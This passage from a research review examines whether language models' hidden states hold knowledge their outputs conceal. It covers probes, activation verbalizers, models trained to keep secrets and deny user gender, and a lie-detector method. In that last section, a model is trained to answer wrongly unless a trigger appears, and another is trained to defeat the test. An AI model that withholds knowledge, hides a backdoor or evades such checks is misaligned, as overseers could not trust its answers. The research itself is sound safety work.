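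When two other language models graded the answers strictly, the classifier predicted which of Qwen3-4B's answers were correct with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe. Qwen3-4B often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognise without knowing any logic. A classifier that used only measures of the question's difficulty, such as the number of premises, also beat every probe that read the hidden states before the model began to answer.

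The grading method also mattered. Keyword grading counted 15.7% of the answers as correct, but the stricter grading counted only 5.5%. Keywords are part of an answer's visible text, so a probe can learn to predict the keyword grade without learning whether the answer is right.

### How much of the earlier evidence this affects

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their evidence is strongest when a model chooses between two fixed answers and strongly favours one of them. Llama-2 and Mistral did something similar when they compared numbers in different notations, nearly always choosing the second number. Comparing the probabilities they gave the two numbers would show how much of the gap between their answers and the probes came from this bias.

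Gekhman and colleagues found a 40% gap between internal and external knowledge of facts. A misplaced threshold can't explain this gap, because their measure depends only on how answers are ranked, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Their probe also beat the model's own judgement of each answer, which is close to a logit margin. The probe couldn't have relied much on the wording of the answers, since the right ones couldn't be identified from wording alone.

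The tasks also differ in that a model has to construct a verdict about a new argument or an ant's position, but retrieve the name of someone's husband. Output scores could contain nearly all of a model's verdicts about arguments and still omit many facts it has stored. Villuri and colleagues tested only artificial tasks in English and models with at most 8 billion weights, so their general conclusion goes beyond their results.

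### What hidden states add to everything else

Earlier studies often compared a probe with only one or two measures taken from the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined many such measures and asked how much the hidden states added. Their baseline used the answer and its format, the full text, the token probabilities, the agreement between repeated samples, and the question itself. They measured the gain as

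$$\Delta = \text{AUC}(\text{output} + \text{hidden states}) - \text{AUC}(\text{output})$$

In one task, models had to give the catalogue identifiers of security weaknesses and methods of attack, and any identifier they gave that wasn't in the catalogue counted as an error. The other task used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| Model and task | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
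|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Hidden states alone detected wrong identifiers very well, but combining them with the output barely improved on using the output alone. There was little room for improvement on that task, because Qwen's errors could be detected from the identifier alone with an AUC of 0.98. In all four cases, the gains were about 14–17% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. On the multiple-choice questions, hidden states alone did slightly better than everything in the output combined.

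These results concern detecting errors, which requires less than knowing the right answer. A model's hidden states may show that a question is hard for it without containing anything about the solution. Kazei (2026) tested for this in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* by comparing probes with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, topic and expected difficulty. On 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers, which is within the noise.

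For Llama 3.2 3B, on two other sets of questions, the advantage was 21–25 points, between two and six times Qwen's advantage on the same questions. Hidden states can therefore carry much more information about correctness in one model than in another of similar size. Meta had trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, which may have led Llama to represent whether it was likely to be right. Kazei found no description of similar training for Qwen3.

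Another way to check whether a probe relies on question difficulty is to train it on a different model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. On standard question sets, the probes that used the model's own hidden states did no better. The researchers suspected that this was because models tend to get the same questions right, which would make it hard to detect information that only one of them has.

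A real signal in a model's hidden states may still track something other than truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned. When a wrong answer comes from a strong association, as might happen if a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington State, the hidden states closely resemble those behind a correct answer. Errors without such an association are easier to detect.

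### Tools that put hidden states into words

Some researchers use a second language model instead of a probe. They insert a hidden state from the model under study into the second model and ask a question in ordinary language, such as which country a person comes from. The answer is much easier to understand than a probe's score, but it could come from the second model's own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They used Llama 3.1 8B both as the model being read and as the interpreter. A version trained to interpret hidden states answered 64% of the questions correctly. The ordinary model, given only the original text, also answered 64% correctly.

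The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the hidden states. An ordinary Llama given only this reconstruction did at least as well as the trained interpreter in four of the six categories. So an interpreter could succeed by recovering the words "United States" from the hidden states and then recalling for itself that the currency is the dollar.

When the interpreter and the model under study knew different things, the interpreter's descriptions often reflected its own knowledge instead of the other model's, and sometimes included facts the other model had never learned. A fluent description of a hidden state is therefore poor evidence of the studied model's knowledge unless researchers know that the interpreter couldn't have supplied the answer.

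### Models with a secret word

Most studies have no independent way to establish what a model knows but doesn't say. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by training models to have particular secrets. They trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it. The word never appeared in the training examples, so each model had to infer it from the hints, much as GPT-3.5 had inferred the names of cities from distances. Another model learned to give advice suited to a woman, or to a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender. A third, based on Llama 3.3 70B, followed coded instructions in its prompt without revealing them.

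The researchers first confirmed that the models used their secrets. When asked for hints about any word, the word models consistently chose the secret one. The gender models gave appropriate answers to new questions that depended on the user's gender. By Cummins's standard, these secrets are good candidates for beliefs, since the models could use them in situations that weren't in their training.

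A smaller model then tried to guess each secret from one exchange, with or without readings of the hidden states. In ordinary conversations, the readings improved its guesses in most cases. Readings from the original models, before they had learned the secrets, didn't help it guess the word or the user's gender. The guesser was the same in both conditions, so its own knowledge alone can't explain the improvement.

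When the researchers asked for the secrets directly, starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" worked better than reading the hidden states. It revealed the user's gender and the coded instructions more than 90% of the time. Nearly every method worked poorly on the models whose secret was a word, although asking for the word in another language helped considerably. The models would therefore state most of these secrets under the right prompt, even though they didn't normally do so.

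Reading the hidden states worked less well on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret. Cywiński and colleagues think this was especially true of the word models. A failed reading at one moment is weak evidence that a model doesn't know something, since a person also keeps her beliefs about zebras while thinking about something else.

Training can also distort the results. In an earlier draft, readings of the word models were much more successful because the researchers had trained those models only on conversations about the secret. This left traces of the secret in the hidden states whatever the models were doing. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

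### Recognising the right answer among decoys

Police in some countries use a concealed information test, in which they show a suspect a true detail of a crime among several plausible false ones. A stronger bodily response to the true detail suggests that the suspect recognises it. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) adapted the test to multiple-choice questions.

For each question that a model is known to answer correctly, the method takes the hidden state at the end of the correct option and subtracts the average hidden state at the end of the wrong ones. Averaging these differences over many questions gives a direction $w$. For a new question, the method scores each option by how far its hidden state $x_j$ lies along that direction, and selects the highest:

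$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_j \; x_j \cdot w$$

When eight models were prompted to give wrong answers, the method still identified the right option 70–87% of the time. On questions the models didn't know, it was right only 28–40% of the time, close to the chance rate of 25%. A probe that could answer the questions by itself would have done better on the unknown ones, so the method depends on what the model has learned.

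A reading may also follow what a model says instead of what it knows. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a truth probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. Dingeto describes a related problem in questions with two options. If a model is lying, a probe can get the right answer by taking the opposite of the model's, and one such probe was right 98.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones, a test that the recognition method passed.

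#### What happens when the knowledge is removed

The most informative check compares a model that withholds an answer with one that has lost it. Dingeto trained a version of Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the method still recognised 85% of the withheld answers. Dingeto also put Gemma 2 9B through unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a subject. Recognition fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer.

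When the unlearning targeted only cybersecurity, recognition of answers in that subject fell to 34%. It also fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry, so the training did some damage to other subjects. Still, the largest loss was in cybersecurity, which is good evidence that the method detects subject knowledge and not just the form of the options.

To test whether the model uses this information, Dingeto added the direction $w$ to the hidden states of a wrong option. Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% with a random direction. Adding $w$ can therefore change the model's answer, though it usually didn't. Removing the direction didn't show that the model needs it, so other parts of the hidden state may carry the same information.

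A low reading is harder to interpret than a high one. Other researchers have found that a little further training can restore much of what unlearning seemed to remove, so some of the knowledge may remain in the weights in a form that the method can't detect. Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the test. Recognition fell to the level for unknown questions, but the model still answered 71% of questions correctly when the prompt contained its trigger.
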